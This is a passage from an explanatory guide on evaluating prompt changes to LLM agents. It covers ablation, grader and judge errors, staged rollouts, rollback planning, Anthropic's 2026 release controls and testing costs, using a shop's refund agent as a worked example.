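The number of runs needed rises with the number of lines in the prompt. With 60 lines and 432 runs per version, the developer needs 61 × 432, or 26,352 runs. Even if no line matters, a 5% significance threshold will produce about three false positives among 60 comparisons, so any line that seems important needs a second test on new tasks.

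Deleting a line also makes the input shorter, which can help by itself. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, tested a suspicion that instructions inside retrieved records of old work were harming the agents. Over four runs of each case, deleting the suspect lines added 0.60 successes per case, while deleting the same number of other lines at random added 0.48. The paper concluded that the length of the records did the harm, not the instructions. Without the random deletions for comparison, it would probably have blamed the instructions.

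Ablation misses lines that matter only in combination. Suppose the shop's prompt states the 30-day rule in two places. Deleting either copy changes nothing, so both look useless, but late refunds start again when the developer deletes both. The developer should test the shortened prompt as a whole before releasing it.

Testing additions one at a time has the opposite weakness, because two new lines may each be harmless alone but do damage together, as Anthropic reported of its limits on message length. Parts of a prompt can also partly cancel each other's effects. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026), task descriptions and retrieved evidence worked well together, but adding a memory of earlier dialogue weakened the result.

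A long prompt has too many combinations of lines to test them all. Sixty lines form 1,770 pairs, before counting groups of three. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) covers every combination of just three kinds of constraint, which took 27 conditions and 22,140 evaluations across five models. It takes fewer tests to delete all the lines on one subject together, such as everything about refunds, and split the group only if the result changes.

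### When the grader is wrong

All these comparisons depend on judging correctly whether each run passed. The judge can be a program, a language model or a person, and each makes mistakes.

A grading program with a bug makes the same mistake every time. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. The score rose to 95% after repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from each.

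An answer key can also mark agents wrong for following instructions. METR found tasks that told agents to reach a stated score while the grader required them to exceed it, so models that stopped at the target failed. The shop's tests could likewise mark correct answers wrong if it extends its return period over Christmas and nobody updates the expected answers. When every run of a task fails, the developer should check the task for errors before looking for a fault in the agent.

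A model judge can assess tone and clarity, which a program can't, but it may reward style when it is supposed to grade the decision. To check for this, the developer can take a correct refusal and make it longer and warmer without changing the decision. Both versions should get the same mark. The developer can also write a charming reply that promises a refund the shop doesn't owe, which should fail. To find out whether the agent actually paid a refund, the developer should check the database rather than ask the judge. For qualities that do need a model judge, Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each, letting it answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, and regularly comparing its grades with those of human experts.

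An audit needs only a modest sample. The developer can draw 50 passes and 50 failures at random from both versions and have someone who knows the policy regrade them without seeing the original grades or which version produced them. Sampling passes and failures separately matters because failures are rare, and a simple random sample might contain only a handful.

Even moderate judge error makes a test much weaker. Suppose the judge misses 20% of real failures and wrongly fails 5% of good runs. True failure rates of 10% and 5% then appear as 12.5% and 8.75%, and the number of runs needed per version rises from 432 to about 1,060. This calculation assumes the judge is equally accurate on both versions. If the new prompt produces warmer replies and the judge gives warmer replies higher scores, the new version can score higher without being better, and more runs will make the false result look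 more certain.

### Releasing to a few customers first

A fix can pass its tests and still be inadequately tested. Huo and colleagues say developers have no widely accepted standard for when an agent's test suite is sufficient. They recommend a full trial in a copy of the production environment, followed by monitoring, a way for users to report problems, and a procedure for restoring the previous version.

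In a gradual release, a small share of customers gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. The harness should assign versions by customer, not by request, so that nobody's agent changes halfway through a conversation. Both groups should run at the same time, because a comparison of this month with last month would also include the effects of a sale, a holiday or a change at the model provider.

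Releasing the new version to a few customers first limits the damage it can do, but gives little evidence of whether the fix works. If the shop gives it to 5% of customers for a month, the agent will handle about 30 late refund requests and 450 other conversations. The old version tried to grant 32 of 600 late refund requests, so even a useless fix would have a 19% chance of granting none of the 30. A severe fault, such as refusing every refund, would show up within days. The developer should rely on the tests for evidence of improvement and use the release to look for unexpected problems.

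The most useful number to watch after the kettle fix is how often the refund tool rejects a call. These rejections cost the shop nothing and show whether the agent still treats late orders as eligible for refunds. The developer should also watch refusals, complaints, transfers to human staff and the cost per conversation, and read some traces each week. Huo and colleagues suggest automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and for steps that fail repeatedly.

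A rollback has to restore the prompt, tool descriptions, model settings and harness that worked together. If the developer restores an old prompt that says the month comes first but keeps a tool that now returns "4 March 2026", the agent will run with a combination nobody tested. The shop should also decide beforehand who may roll back a release and what would trigger a rollback, such as two wrongly refused customers in a day. A rollback does not recover money already paid or emails already sent, so changes to how the agent makes payments or sends emails should be released most slowly.

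### Anthropic's controls of April 2026

After Claude Code's decline in the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced changes to how it tests and releases the product. Most of the changes correspond to known failures.

| Control | Failure it addresses | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, with continued ablation | Weeks of narrower testing missed the harm from the length limits | Tasks that no evaluation covers |
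| Limiting a change to the model it targets | Limits meant for the wordy Opus 4.7 also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Harm to the target model itself |
| Soak periods, more evaluations and gradual rollout for any change that might reduce intelligence | Users disliked medium effort, and the length limits lowered quality | Changes that nobody expects to affect quality |
| More staff on the exact public build | Internal use did not reproduce customers' problems | Habits that staff do not share, such as returning to old sessions |
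| Automated code review with access to related code | Reviewers missed the bug that kept clearing old reasoning | Faults outside the code |

(In a soak period, a change runs for some time under observation before its wider release.)

The second control would have protected users of the older models but not users of Opus 4.7, which showed the same 3% drop. Anthropic put it into practice by adding guidance to CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads. This guidance is itself a written instruction, and release software that rejects any prompt line that doesn't name a target model would enforce the rule more reliably.

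The first control needs large enough samples to detect small drops in performance. At a success rate of about 80%, detecting a three-point drop takes hundreds of paired tasks. Anthropic does not give the size of its evaluations, and its announcement describes plans but no results, so it is not evidence that the controls work.

Some other companies follow similar routines. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs separate sets of tests for quality and regressions. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript replays real user projects and gets figures on quality, cost, speed and errors within six hours of a model change. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, added its tests only after the product was in wide use and took three months to build the system. Anthropic, which reports both companies' practices, doesn't say how many bad releases the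 tests prevented.

### What a small team can afford

How much a team can test a fix depends mostly on the price of a run. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays of old fixes cost about 12 cents each, while a complex run on a frontier model can cost $5 or more.

| Test | Runs in total | At 12 cents a run | At $5 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, three runs with each version | 240 | $29 | $1,200 |
| Failures from 10% to 5%, unpaired | 864 | $104 | $4,320 |
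| Successes from 80% to 77%, unpaired | 5,880 | $706 | $29,400 |

In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000. His own experiments cost only $227 for 7,605 runs. To reduce the number of runs, he uses a sequential test, which updates a score after each run and stops when the score crosses a limit set in advance. If the money runs out first, the verdict is "inconclusive" instead of a pass. He reports 78% fewer runs, but he is an independent researcher testing his own tool. Checking an ordinary significance test after every run and stopping at the first significant result would produce many more false alarms. Bhardwaj also saves money by analysing recorded runs, though recordings of the old version cannot show how the agent will respond to a new prompt.

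Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks from real failures a good start for a test set, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, a guide to automated checks for Claude Code, recommends running the set on a schedule and after every change to the agent's instructions. If the pass rate drops, someone reviews the change before it goes in. The team responsible for an incident adds a permanent test for it to the set.

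A set of this size can detect only large changes. With one run of each task per version, if no task gets worse, at least six have to improve before McNemar's test gives a p-value below 5%. On 50 tasks, that is a gain of 12 percentage points. The shop can still learn a lot from 40 such tasks, about 30 extra runs of the kettle conversation with each version, and an hour spent reading the failures. For smaller effects, it has to rely on being able to reverse the change easily and on a code check for payments that are hard to reverse.
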